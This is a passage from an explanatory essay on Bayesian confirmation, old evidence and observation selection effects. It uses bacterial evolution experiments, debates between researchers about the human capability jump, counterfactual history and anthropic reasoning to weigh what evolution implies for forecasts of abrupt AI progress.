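The probability of the data if the hypothesis is false is then 1 as well, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An overdetermined outcome also gives a ratio near 1, but for a different reason. Pope puts P(S | not-G) near 1 because he thinks culture was bound to cause a jump, which is a claim about evolution. Someone who puts it near 1 because the jump happened would have to do the same for every past event, and could never learn anything from history.

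#### Pretending not to know

Colin Howson's answer is to remove the old evidence from what the person knows and ask how much their odds would change if they learned it now. This works well for simple cases. Someone who has already seen a series of coin tosses can still work out how probable those results would be with a fair coin and with a biased one.

Sprenger agrees that confirmation depends on counterfactual credences of some kind but sees several difficulties with Howson's version. One, raised by Charles Chihara, is that other beliefs may imply the evidence, so removing only the evidence isn't enough. A forecaster who tries to forget the rise of humans would also have to forget cities, aircraft and contraception. Using the credences people had before they learned the evidence doesn't always work either, because they may have become convinced gradually, or might never have thought of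 the hypothesis without the evidence, and in the case of human evolution nobody ever had such credences. Sprenger concludes that Howson's counterfactual credences are so indefinite that we can hardly tell whether the evidence supports the hypothesis strongly, weakly or not at all.

Pope and Mowshowitz seem to be setting aside different knowledge. Pope sets aside the outcome but keeps his understanding of how culture releases learning, which makes a jump look almost certain. Mowshowitz is thinking of most people, who didn't understand the mechanism until they saw the result. A forecaster should keep whatever they could have learned about the mechanism without the human outcome, such as how fast brains learn and how little other animals pass on. They should discard any confidence they gained in the mechanism because it explained the outcome, since keeping it would mean still using the outcome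 as evidence.

#### Learning that a hypothesis explains the evidence

Daniel Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto all published another answer in 1983, which is that scientists do learn something new. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit, but he had to discover that his theory accounted for it, and on this view that discovery raises the theory's probability.

Jeffrey's proof that a theory becomes more probable when we learn that it implies the evidence needs a questionable assumption. It assumes that learning that a theory makes a definite prediction about the evidence, right or wrong, doesn't make the theory less probable. Sprenger objects that definite predictions make a theory worth investigating, not likely to be true. The assumption also means that if the theory seemed equally likely to imply the evidence or its opposite, finding that it implies the evidence must at least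 double its probability, which is impossible if that probability was already above 50%.

Sprenger combines the two approaches in his own solution by asking how discovering an explanation would change the credences of someone who didn't take the old evidence for granted. *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Hartmann and Fitelson, 2015) also relaxes the earlier assumptions. Both solutions allow a hypothesis to explain the evidence without logically implying it. That is necessary for the evolution example, because no general tendency logically implies that humans would rise as they did.

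Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that these solutions are either unsound or under-motivated. Pregel (2023) objects that Sprenger has changed the question, since the scientists already knew the evidence when their confidence rose. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, rejects the whole approach and maintains that ordinary Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution.

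Learning that a general factor would explain the human jump is of limited use when a rival explains it equally well. It is also easy to invent a hypothesis that explains a known fact. *Problem of Old Evidence*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses a "Dr. Bad" whose theory of gravity is tailored to Mercury's orbit. One safeguard is to count only predictions made in advance, but this discards a lot of good evidence. Another is to favour theories with short descriptions. Einstein's theory is too concise to have information about Mercury built into it. "Optimisers tend to produce abrupt gains in capability" is also short, but "abrupt" is vague enough to fit many histories.

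In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) propose that old evidence confirms a hypothesis when we become more confident that the hypothesis is the *only* way to account for it. On this view, Pope's essay weakens the support for a general factor by offering another way to account for the human jump. Research that found culture insufficient would strengthen that support. In the table of likelihood ratios above, a forecaster whose confidence in explanations specific to evolution fell from 50% to 10% would raise the ratio from 2 to about 9, even though they would be no more certain of the human outcome than before.

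## Partial substitutes for the missing comparison

Nobody can rerun human evolution without the general factor, but a forecaster can partly make up for this with experiments on fast-evolving organisms, the histories of other species, or a careful argument about how events could have gone differently. Each is useful only as far as it narrows the range of plausible values for P(S | not-G), the probability of the outcome without the general factor.

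One example is the claim that capability can jump abruptly. S is the fast rise of human technology after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, G is the claim that capability rises steeply once intelligence passes a threshold, and T is a similar jump in AI. Someone with little idea what would have happened without a threshold might put P(S | not-G) anywhere from 5% to 95%. With the other illustrative numbers from the general-factor model unchanged, the likelihood ratio for G could then range from 18 to just under 1, and the forecast for T from 54% to 24%.

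### Rerunning evolution in bacteria

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the "tape of life" from a point in the distant past, and expected a very different living world to result. He thought nobody could perform the experiment, but biologists have since performed many small versions of it (Blount et al., 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*).

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations that were identical except for a harmless genetic marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold over six to seven generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can later revive. The medium contains a little glucose for food and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen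 is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to use citrate. By generation 31,500, one had, and its numbers later grew several-fold.

One population in twelve is 8%, but with a single success the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 38%. The count also doesn't explain why that population evolved the ability. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) compared two explanations. The ability might have needed a very rare mutation that was equally unlikely at any time. Or earlier mutations might have changed the population's genes in a way that made the final step easier, which biologists call *historical contingency*. Those earlier mutations are the equivalent of G, and the frozen samples let the researchers restart evolution from before they occurred.

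The researchers ran three sets of replays. In the first, they grew populations under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they spread huge numbers of cells on plates containing citrate and waited for 59 or 45 days.

| Experiment | Replays from before generation 20,000 | Evolved citrate use | Replays from generation 20,000 or later | Evolved citrate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
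| Original conditions | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Plates, 59 days | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| Plates, 45 days | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

If the chance had been the same at every stage, the successes should have been spread across early and late samples. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled each experiment's results a million times and counted how often the successes came from samples as late as those actually observed. The third experiment was inconclusive on its own (p = 0.08), but the three together gave a p-value below 0.0001.

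The first experiment gives the most direct estimate of P(S | not-G), because it copied the conditions in which citrate use originally evolved. Citrate use evolved in four of the 30 replays that started at generation 30,500 or later, and in none of the 42 that started earlier. Laplace's rule gives probabilities of 5/32, or 16%, for the late samples and 1/44, or 2%, for the early ones. The evolution of citrate use within 3,700 generations would then be evidence for a late genetic background over an early one by a factor of about 7.

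That factor is probably too high, since the dividing line at generation 30,500 comes from looking at the results. Zero successes in 42 replays is also compatible with a true rate as high as 7%, which would reduce the ratio to about 2. Still, the replays put a rough ceiling on the probability for the early background, which could previously have been almost anything up to and including the rate for the late one.

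#### Learning the mechanism later

The replays estimated a probability before anybody knew which mutations were involved. In 2012 the team identified the final step by sequencing 29 genomes (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*). A stretch of DNA had been copied, which placed the gene for a citrate transporter, normally inactive when oxygen is present, next to a switch that turned it on. The team also grouped the replayed samples by branch of the population's family tree. In the branch that eventually produced the citrate users, 8 of 37 samples had evolved citrate use in the replays, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. This suggests that at least two earlier mutations had helped, one before the branches separated and one afterwards.

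Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, tested whether the original ancestor lacked something it needed to benefit from the final step. They inserted an equivalent of the final mutation into older strains. It raised fitness by 2.4% in the genetic background where it had evolved, but it probably also raised fitness in the original ancestor, by about 1%. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%.

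Leon and colleagues conclude that early bacteria with the mutation would have lost out to competitors with more useful ones. Some lineages then evolved in ways that made the mutation harmful. It could succeed only in a lineage where it was still beneficial or had become beneficial again, and only after competition had slowed down. So the first guess about the mechanism was at best incomplete, but the replay counts were still good evidence about the probability. In the human case there are no such counts, so an error about the mechanism directly distorts the estimate.

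#### Which conditions to hold fixed

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) deny that citrate use depended on history at all. They are parties to the dispute, defending their own earlier experiments. When they gave *E. coli* citrate as its only food, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations. When they kept Lenski's mixture of glucose and citrate but moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers.

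Minnich and Hovde used a different strain, K-12. The citrate transporter expels another useful molecule for each citrate it brings in. K-12 can recover that molecule, but Lenski's strain has a broken gene and needs a further mutation to do so. Minnich and Hovde think that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve populations would probably have become citrate users quickly. They also estimate that the two mutations Lenski's strain needed would occur together about once in 10^14 cells, roughly the number that had lived by generation 33,000, so there is no need to suppose that earlier mutations helped.

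That calculation doesn't explain why all 17 successes in the replays came from generation 20,000 or later. But their experiments do show how much the answer depends on which conditions are held fixed. The same ability evolved in one of twelve populations over decades in one setting, and repeatedly within weeks in another. A forecaster considering human evolution similarly has to say whether the climate, the ancestral species and its way of life stay the same.

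*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* (2024) points out that "contingency" can mean either that an event was unlikely or that it depended on an earlier event and was quite likely once that had happened. This ambiguity makes the argument harder to follow. Only the second meaning affects the likelihood ratio, since an outcome that is equally unlikely with and without a threshold is no evidence about thresholds.

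#### What the bacteria imply about humans

Other outcomes of Lenski's experiment were highly repeatable. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while any two populations usually differed by only a few percent. So natural selection in one laboratory produced both a nearly inevitable outcome and one that happened once in twelve tries. A forecaster can't tell which kind of outcome human technology was just from knowing that natural selection was at work.

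For that reason, the bacteria don't narrow P(S | not-G) for humans, and the range should stay at 5% to 95%. They are a good example of how to get the missing number when researchers can go back to a starting point without the suspected cause. They are also a reason to distrust anyone who is certain, from the end result alone, that the human jump was inevitable or a fluke.

### Chimpanzees and a late change in selection

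The obvious comparison is with chimpanzees. Humans split from them only a few million years ago but are far better at technology, which is why some people believe in a threshold.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains the gap without one. He thinks selection on the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees hardly favoured the ability to invent things, do science or build on other people's knowledge, because a chimpanzee's success at raising offspring depends mostly on other skills. Fairly simple changes could therefore have made apes much better at technology, but selection did not favour them because they brought little benefit at the time. When circumstances changed and these abilities became useful, they improved quickly.

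One commenter on this argument compared it to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late. Years of physics make the new subject easy, so a graph of the physicist's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump that a graph of their ability in physics would not. The jump reflects when they started algebra, and someone who had studied it from the beginning would have improved gradually.

Christiano makes two claims that belong in different parts of the calculation. The first is that capability would have risen much more smoothly during evolution if selection had favoured it all along. This raises P(S | not-G), because it gives an ordinary cause for the jump. The second is that AI developers always select for whatever makes their systems useful, so they won't leave simple improvements unmade for long. This lowers the forecast for T.

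#### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, finds the argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". He gave the first claim about 50% and the second about 30%.

On the first claim, he considers three reasons why other animals have so little culture, with very rough probabilities for which matters most:

- Culture isn't worth much to an animal until its other abilities are good enough (40%).
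- Culture would have been useful, but selection had trouble favouring it (45%).
- The skills that culture requires are complex, and are hard to evolve without a lot of other mental equipment (15%).

Only the second fits Christiano's account well. Selection might have had trouble favoring language, because it is no use to a lone speaker and a listener can't be sure a speaker is honest. But Ngo notes that chimpanzees have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. He therefore finds it hard to see why culture would have been blocked for so long if it was even more useful.

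The first reason would make a jump natural regardless of how selection was acting. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time. The skill then survives an average of 10 attempts, counting the one that fails. At 95%, it survives an average of 20. A five-point improvement doubles the time that others have to build on the skill, and going from 95% to 97.5% would double it again. One reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that the argument isn't conclusive, but thought copying accuracy matters more when skills build on each other.

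On the second claim, Ngo doubts that human developers are so good at noticing simple improvements. AI researchers, for example, dismissed neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If developers also overlook simple improvements, AI could jump for much the same reason humans did, even if Christiano is right about evolution. The human case would then be evidence that optimisers tend to miss simple but powerful changes.

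A commenter multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and got only a 15% chance that both of Christiano's claims hold, if they are independent. The commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a fast AI takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of argument makes it less certain that people are still discussing the right thing, and leaves out more considerations.

Ngo's 45% is the probability he assigned to an explanation, knowing how humans turned out. Using it as P(S | not-G) would also be a mistake, because P(S | not-G) depends on how likely selection was to start favouring culture late and strongly.

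#### Testing the counterfactual

Chimpanzees don't help much in deciding between the two accounts. Both predict that chimpanzees would have no advanced technology, one because they are below a threshold and the other because they never went through the change in selection that caused the human jump. Observing that they have none therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. A more informative species would be one whose ancestors had faced strong selection for culture over a very long period. Slow, steady progress in that species would favour Christiano's account, and a long period of little progress followed by a jump would favour a threshold.

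Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for many generations, always choosing the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano should expect their progress to be much smoother than ours was, while Ngo leans slightly towards expecting that it wouldn't be. Nobody is going to run this experiment, but researchers could simulate populations of learners that copy each other, selecting for copying from the start in half the runs and only late in the other half. If capability jumped in both halves, that would count against Christiano's explanation, at least for simulated learners.

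Christiano's argument narrows the range, mostly by raising its lower end. Because he offers a specific and fairly ordinary cause, it is hard to maintain that a jump without a threshold had only a 5% chance. Someone who finds his account plausible but shares some of Ngo's doubts might put P(S | not-G) between 30% and 90%. Across that range, the likelihood ratio for a threshold falls from 3 to 1, and the forecast for T falls from 38% to 25%.

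### Kulveit's doubt that anyone understands the transition

That range assumes the candidate explanations are roughly the right ones. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks people know too little about the human transition to assume this. He was responding to Pope's claim that culture caused the jump by letting knowledge survive the death of the individual who learned it.

Kulveit calls this account of evolution something between speculative and wrong. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that many species evolved ways of doing it long before humans existed. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers' hormones affect their offspring before birth, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, and these neurons appear to support learning by imitation. If channels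 like these had already evolved, it is odd that such a large benefit from them would have gone unused.

He suggests that culture also mattered because ideas and customs themselves began to evolve once they spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. This second search was much faster than genetic evolution, and it found fire, symbolic language and trade. On this account, the ability to transmit knowledge might have existed long before there was anything worth transmitting. He illustrates this with a fantasy world where anyone who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that makes them 50% fitter. Animals there might be able to copy the string easily and still gain nothing until one of them stumbled on it.

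Comparing living species is an unreliable way to decide between these accounts. Human genes have been adapting to culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, so a trait that distinguishes us from chimpanzees today could be a result of the transition rather than its cause. As Kulveit notes, chihuahuas are much more loyal and harmless than wolves, but it doesn't follow that they came about because their ancestors were unusually loyal and harmless.

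A commenter replied that Kulveit's examples are far weaker than speech. A dam changes the young beavers' surroundings but doesn't teach them anything they could improve on, and an animal that imitates a movement doesn't learn why it works. Pope's argument might therefore survive in a weaker form, in which animals pass on some of what they learn but can't build on it over generations. Researchers could test this by measuring how much young animals of various species learn from their elders and whether they ever improve on it. A species that learned a great deal from its elders and built on it for many generations without a jump would be evidence against Pope's argument.

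Not knowing the mechanism widens the range for the likelihood ratio again, but doesn't make the ratio 1. Kulveit's argument undermines Pope's reason for thinking a jump was almost certain without a threshold, and it casts doubt on whether Christiano's change in selection happened as he describes. Someone persuaded by it might put the probability of a jump without a threshold at 10% to 90%, which gives a likelihood ratio between 9 and 1 and a forecast for T between 50% and 25%. Kulveit thinks that if culture did set off a second search, that is more evidence for abrupt change in AI than against it. But this concerns what the two cases share, and would affect T through a different general factor.

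### Rules for historical counterfactuals

Historians and political scientists have the same problem with wars and revolutions. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out criteria for judging claims about what would have happened:

- The claim should state clearly what is different and what follows from it.
- The steps linking the two should be consistent with each other and with the imagined change.
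- The change should require rewriting as little known history as possible.
- The steps should fit well-established theories and statistical patterns.
- The steps should have further implications that somebody can check against the real world.

A standard example of a small change comes from the American Civil War. In 1862, Union soldiers found a dropped copy of General Lee's orders, which led to the battle of Antietam. In a series of novels by Harry Turtledove, a Confederate soldier picks up the copy first, and the South goes on to win the war. This changes almost nothing in the earlier record, but the ending can still be improbable. If it depends on five further steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all five happen is only 33%.

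Checkable steps help, as the economic historian Robert Fogel's 1964 study of American railways shows. To estimate how much the railways had contributed to growth, he compared the actual economy with one in which the country had kept developing canals. The comparison depends on things like the cost of moving goods by water, which can be checked against records.

"Suppose intelligence had no threshold" does badly by these standards. It changes a general fact about minds but leaves open which events would have been different. A better counterfactual would be "suppose the ancestors of humans had faced strong selection for copying each other's skills several million years earlier". This could have happened, and it bears directly on Christiano's claim. Mowshowitz's slow, fitness-loving civilisation changes both what people value and how fast they progress, so it is hard to tell which change would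 be responsible for a different outcome.

Leon and colleagues' experiment on bacteria came close to meeting the criteria. They changed whether the transporter gene was switched on, left the rest of each strain almost unchanged, and measured the result. For human evolution, the forecaster has to reason through the steps instead. Suppose that without a threshold, a late change in selection had a 50% to 90% chance of occurring, and that such a change had a 70% to 95% chance of producing a rise as fast as the real one. If there were no other route to a jump, multiplying the two lower figures together, and then the two upper ones, would put P(S | not-G) between 35% and 86%.

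This range is only slightly narrower than the 30% to 90% range from the chimpanzee comparison, and the inputs are still guesses. The criteria would narrow it more if somebody checked one of the steps. For example, if the number of people sharing knowledge limits how fast technology accumulates, small, isolated groups should tend to have simpler tools than large, connected ones. Archaeologists can look for that pattern, and if it doesn't appear, the forecaster should lower the second of the two probabilities.

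#### Whose counterfactuals?

There is good evidence that people choose counterfactuals to suit what they already believe. In a 1999 study, Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would have developed a gentler form of communism if the party had removed Stalin early. Conservatives tended to reject the idea and liberals were more open to it, in line with their general views of the Soviet system. When he asked specialists to imagine that researchers had found new evidence in the Kremlin archives, they were more critical of the research if its findings contradicted their own view of what could have happened.

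Tetlock's specialists knew far more about Soviet history than anyone knows about the minds of early humans, so a forecaster should expect the same bias here. Somebody who expects a jump in AI will probably find it easy to imagine humans rising slowly, and so will set P(S | not-G) low and treat the human case as strong evidence. Somebody who expects gradual progress will find many ordinary reasons for the human jump. Each can then cite evolution to support the view that produced their reading of it.

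Imagining alternatives in more detail can introduce a different error. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis and found that breaking the possible violent endings into more specific scenarios made those endings seem more likely. The experts' probabilities could add up to well over 100%. A forecaster who lists five vivid ways humans might have risen slowly is likely to underestimate P(S | not-G) for the same reason. Making the probabilities of all the histories, including the actual one, add up to 100% removes the inconsistency, but the result can still depend on how finely the alternatives were divided.

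A better safeguard is to have people with opposite expectations about AI estimate P(S | not-G) separately, using the same counterfactual and writing down their steps before they see each other's answers. If one says 10% to 30% and the other says 70% to 95%, the criteria haven't narrowed the estimate, and the forecaster should use the whole range from 10% to 95%. The written steps will at least show which step they disagree about.

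## Outcomes that would have left no observers

If intelligence had never evolved on Earth, nobody here would be asking how easily it evolves. Researchers recorded the failure when bacteria in Lenski's laboratory did not evolve citrate use, but a planet where intelligence never evolves has nobody to record that failure. The resulting distortion is called an *observation selection effect*.

In an earlier calculation, one success favoured a success rate of 95% over a rate of one in a million by a factor of 950,000, assuming that forecasters would have heard about the case however it turned out. That assumption fails for the evolution of intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on hardly any. Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is still evidence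 that intelligence evolves easily, and the two leading positions give very different likelihood ratios.

### Two assumptions about observers

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person should reason as if they were selected at random from all the observers in some group, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The *self-indication assumption* adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply.

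Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Before looking at their room numbers, people who accept only self-sampling think heads and tails equally likely. If they then find they are in one of the first ten rooms, they should be about 99% confident of heads, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails. People who also accept self-indication start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, and the same discovery brings them to even odds.

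Suppose there are a trillion planets with life. One hypothesis is that intelligence arises on one in ten of them, and the other is that it arises on one in a billion. The first implies about 100 billion planets with intelligent life and the second about 1,000. Both make it practically certain that someone will ask how intelligence evolved, so under self-sampling alone the likelihood ratio is about 1. Under self-indication, if each such planet has about the same number of observers, the ratio is 100 billion divided by 1,000, or 100 million. Someone who had picked a single planet in advance and watched intelligence arise on it would get the same ratio, 0.1 divided by one billionth.

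Under self-sampling, our existence is weaker evidence when there are more planets. With a billion planets, the chance of at least one success under the second hypothesis is 63%, so the ratio is about 1.6. With a thousand planets, that chance is one in a million, and the ratio is about a million.

Many people find some consequences of self-indication hard to accept. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, evolution succeeds on only 1 planet in 10^1000, and self-indication can outweigh almost any scientific evidence for that scenario. Even if everything else favoured it by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. They should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided they initially gave this any chance.

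Self-indication doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though, because it counts only observers who see what we see. We see a planet where intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear and a sky with no sign of anyone else. If intelligence arose quickly and reliably, few observers would see this.

The choice of assumption can matter less to a forecast than one might expect from the gap between 1 and 100 million. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligence is easy to evolve, and that engineers have a 60% chance of building human-level AI by some date if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't. The forecast starts at 45%, stays there under self-sampling, and rises to 60% under self-indication. AI progress is now much more direct evidence than evolution about what engineers can build, so the 60% and the 30% should probably be closer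 together than they would have been in 2012.

### Traits that evolved more than once

A forecaster who doesn't want to rely on self-indication can look for evidence that observers would not necessarily see. Anyone asking about intelligence must have intelligent ancestors, but they need not find that intelligent animals also evolved in other lineages, or that echolocation evolved on their planet. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 100, even under self-sampling.

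The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to get food out of a tube. These cases suggest that getting from the earliest nervous systems to fairly clever animals didn't take extraordinary luck.

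Crows and octopuses provide less evidence about the other steps to human-level intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, as far as anyone knows, so they could have been a fluke that humans, crows and octopuses all inherited. A crow's brain might also work in a way that evolution can't easily extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. Nobody has found a second species with human-level abilities, but this is weaker evidence that such abilities are hard to evolve than it seems, because humans occupied the niche and every other hominid is extinct. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet however easily intelligence evolves.

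### The timing of evolutionary steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime. The time evolution takes and the lifetime of a star have different causes, so Carter saw no reason for them to be similar. If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than the Sun allows, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes far longer, it evolves on very few planets, but observers on those planets will necessarily find that it evolved in time, and probably fairly late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that our evolution had required one or more *hard steps*. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps that were unlikely to happen in the time allowed.

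The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If we hear only about successful attempts, each of the three hardest locks will seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour. A lock that took a million years on average would look no different. So we may learn very little about how hard a step was from the time it took on Earth.

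The model does limit how many hard steps there were. If *n* hard steps all finish within a habitable period of length L, the chance that they finish by time t is (t/L)^n. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. The chance of finishing this early is then 80% with one hard step, 21% with seven, about 1% with twenty and less than one in a billion with a hundred. Several hard steps are also unlikely to have fallen close together. If human intelligence was the last of seven, the chance that any of the other six occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. Luck could therefore explain one hard step between apes and humans, but not a long series of them.

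#### How hard were the steps?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the difficulty of up to four steps: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They assumed that each step had a constant yearly chance of happening once the previous one was complete. Their prior gave equal probability to every order of magnitude of the average waiting time, from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. To correct for observation selection, they divided the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all the steps would finish while Earth was habitable.

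In their model with three steps (life, complex cells and intelligence), the prior gave a 27% chance that intelligence had at least a 1% probability of evolving in Earth's lifetime. The fossil dates reduced this to 0.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 170 against. But most of that change comes from ruling out extremely fast steps. The prior gave real weight to the possibility that complex cells typically evolve within an afternoon, or within a thousand years, and the fossils refute this. Someone who never thought such speeds plausible should update much less.

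For very slow evolutionary steps, the dates barely distinguish a typical wait of a trillion years from one a million times longer, so the prior determines the answer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate what would change their conclusion. With three steps, one would have to assume that none takes more than about 40 billion years on average to get even a 10% chance that the probability of intelligence evolving was above 10%. They consider that limit unrealistically strict. Finding a second, independent origin of life would show that life's origin isn't astronomically improbable, and accepting self-indication would reverse their result.

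#### A late start instead of bad odds

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) suggests that there may have been no hard steps. On this account, humans arrived late because Earth couldn't support them earlier. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, there was too little oxygen even for complex cells.

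They also doubt that a step was improbable just because it seems to have happened once. The first species to take the step may have filled all the available space, or others may have taken it too and died out without a trace. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a one-off event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, so if it had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about it.

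Suppose intelligence depends on one step that takes 400 million years on average once conditions allow it. If conditions had allowed it throughout Earth's history, an arrival as late as ours would be about 5,500 times less likely than with a hard step. If they have allowed it only for the last 400 million years, our arrival date is about 1.4 times more likely than with a hard step. Both figures count only planets where intelligence evolves in time. The oxygen account therefore nearly cancels Carter's evidence against easy intelligence, but it gives little evidence for it.

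Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the later steps had to wait for oxygen. That version still gave a probability of over 60% that intelligence had less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving, largely because their prior allows for enormous waiting times. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted hard steps, and they accept that the rise of oxygen might have been a lucky event. They propose testing their account by looking at the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets, where oxygen should be common on the older ones if they are right. Observation selection would hardly distort that test, since we would be here to do it whatever those planets are like.

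### No nuclear war since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the annual risk of nuclear war were 1%, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 44%. At 0.1%, it would be 92%. Taken at face value, the record favours the lower risk by a factor of about 2.1. But if a nuclear war would have killed everyone, nobody could have observed the alternative, so the record may seem to be no evidence at all.

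*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would destroy all observers. It mainly covers natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed*, applies similar reasoning to nuclear war.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. He imagines a planet where each generation faces a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and where life survives each eruption with probability q. The probability of *k* eruptions in *n* generations, none of them fatal, is proportional to:

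P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × q^k

The last term does not depend on P, so it cancels when we compare two values of P. The remaining formula is the one for estimating a coin's bias from n tosses, so the observed frequency is as good an estimate of P as it would be of the coin's bias.

Suppose half of all eruptions are fatal, and a historian finds 10 eruptions in 100 generations. Given that life survived, a true rate of 18% per generation fits this record about 6 times better than a rate of 10%, because survivors tend to have seen fewer eruptions than average. This effect is behind the anthropic shadow. But surviving all 100 generations was about 74 times as likely at 10% as at 18%, so the combined evidence favours 10% by a factor of about 12.

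Thomas compares the mistake to a study of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food, the researcher learns nothing about the food from the fact that none of them died young. If the researcher had picked ten people in their youth and all of them had reached 100, the researcher would learn a lot. In the example with a trillion planets, under self-sampling we are like the centenarians the researcher sought out, because somebody would be asking the question on either hypothesis. Under self-indication, Earth is more like someone picked in youth.

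Nuclear war differs from the origin of intelligence because people existed before 1945, so there would have been observers however the Cold War went. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, uses a simplified history in which a billion people live before the Cold War and another billion live after it, unless everyone dies. Suppose the chance of extinction was 50% if the risk was high and 10% if it was low. Under self-sampling, the chance of finding oneself after the Cold War is 25% if the risk was high and 45% if it was low, so being here favours low risk by a factor of 1.8. Under self-indication, the expected number of people living afterwards is 0.5 billion if the risk was high and 0.9 billion if it was low, so the factor is also 1.8.

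The ratio is 1 only if we imagine a vast number of such worlds and sample only from people who live after the Cold War. If the sample also includes people who lived before it, the ratio is about 1.4. A weakness of self-sampling is that the result depends on which group we sample from, and the assumption includes no rule for choosing the group.

A nuclear war would probably have left survivors. Suppose it had a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that we fully accept the shadow argument and consider only histories with survivors. The ratio in favour of the lower annual risk then falls only from 2.1 to 2.0. So the decades without a nuclear war are evidence that the risk was low, but the evidence is modest, mainly because 81 years is a short record.

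### Which claims about evolution are affected

For each of the four claims people base on human evolution, a forecaster can ask whether anyone would have existed to observe the opposite outcome.

| Claim | Contrary outcome | Would it have left observers? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search can reach general intelligence | No species becomes intelligent | No |
| One optimiser can produce another | No organism searches for ways to reach goals | Probably not |
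| The new optimiser's goals can differ | Intelligent beings pursue genetic fitness | Yes |
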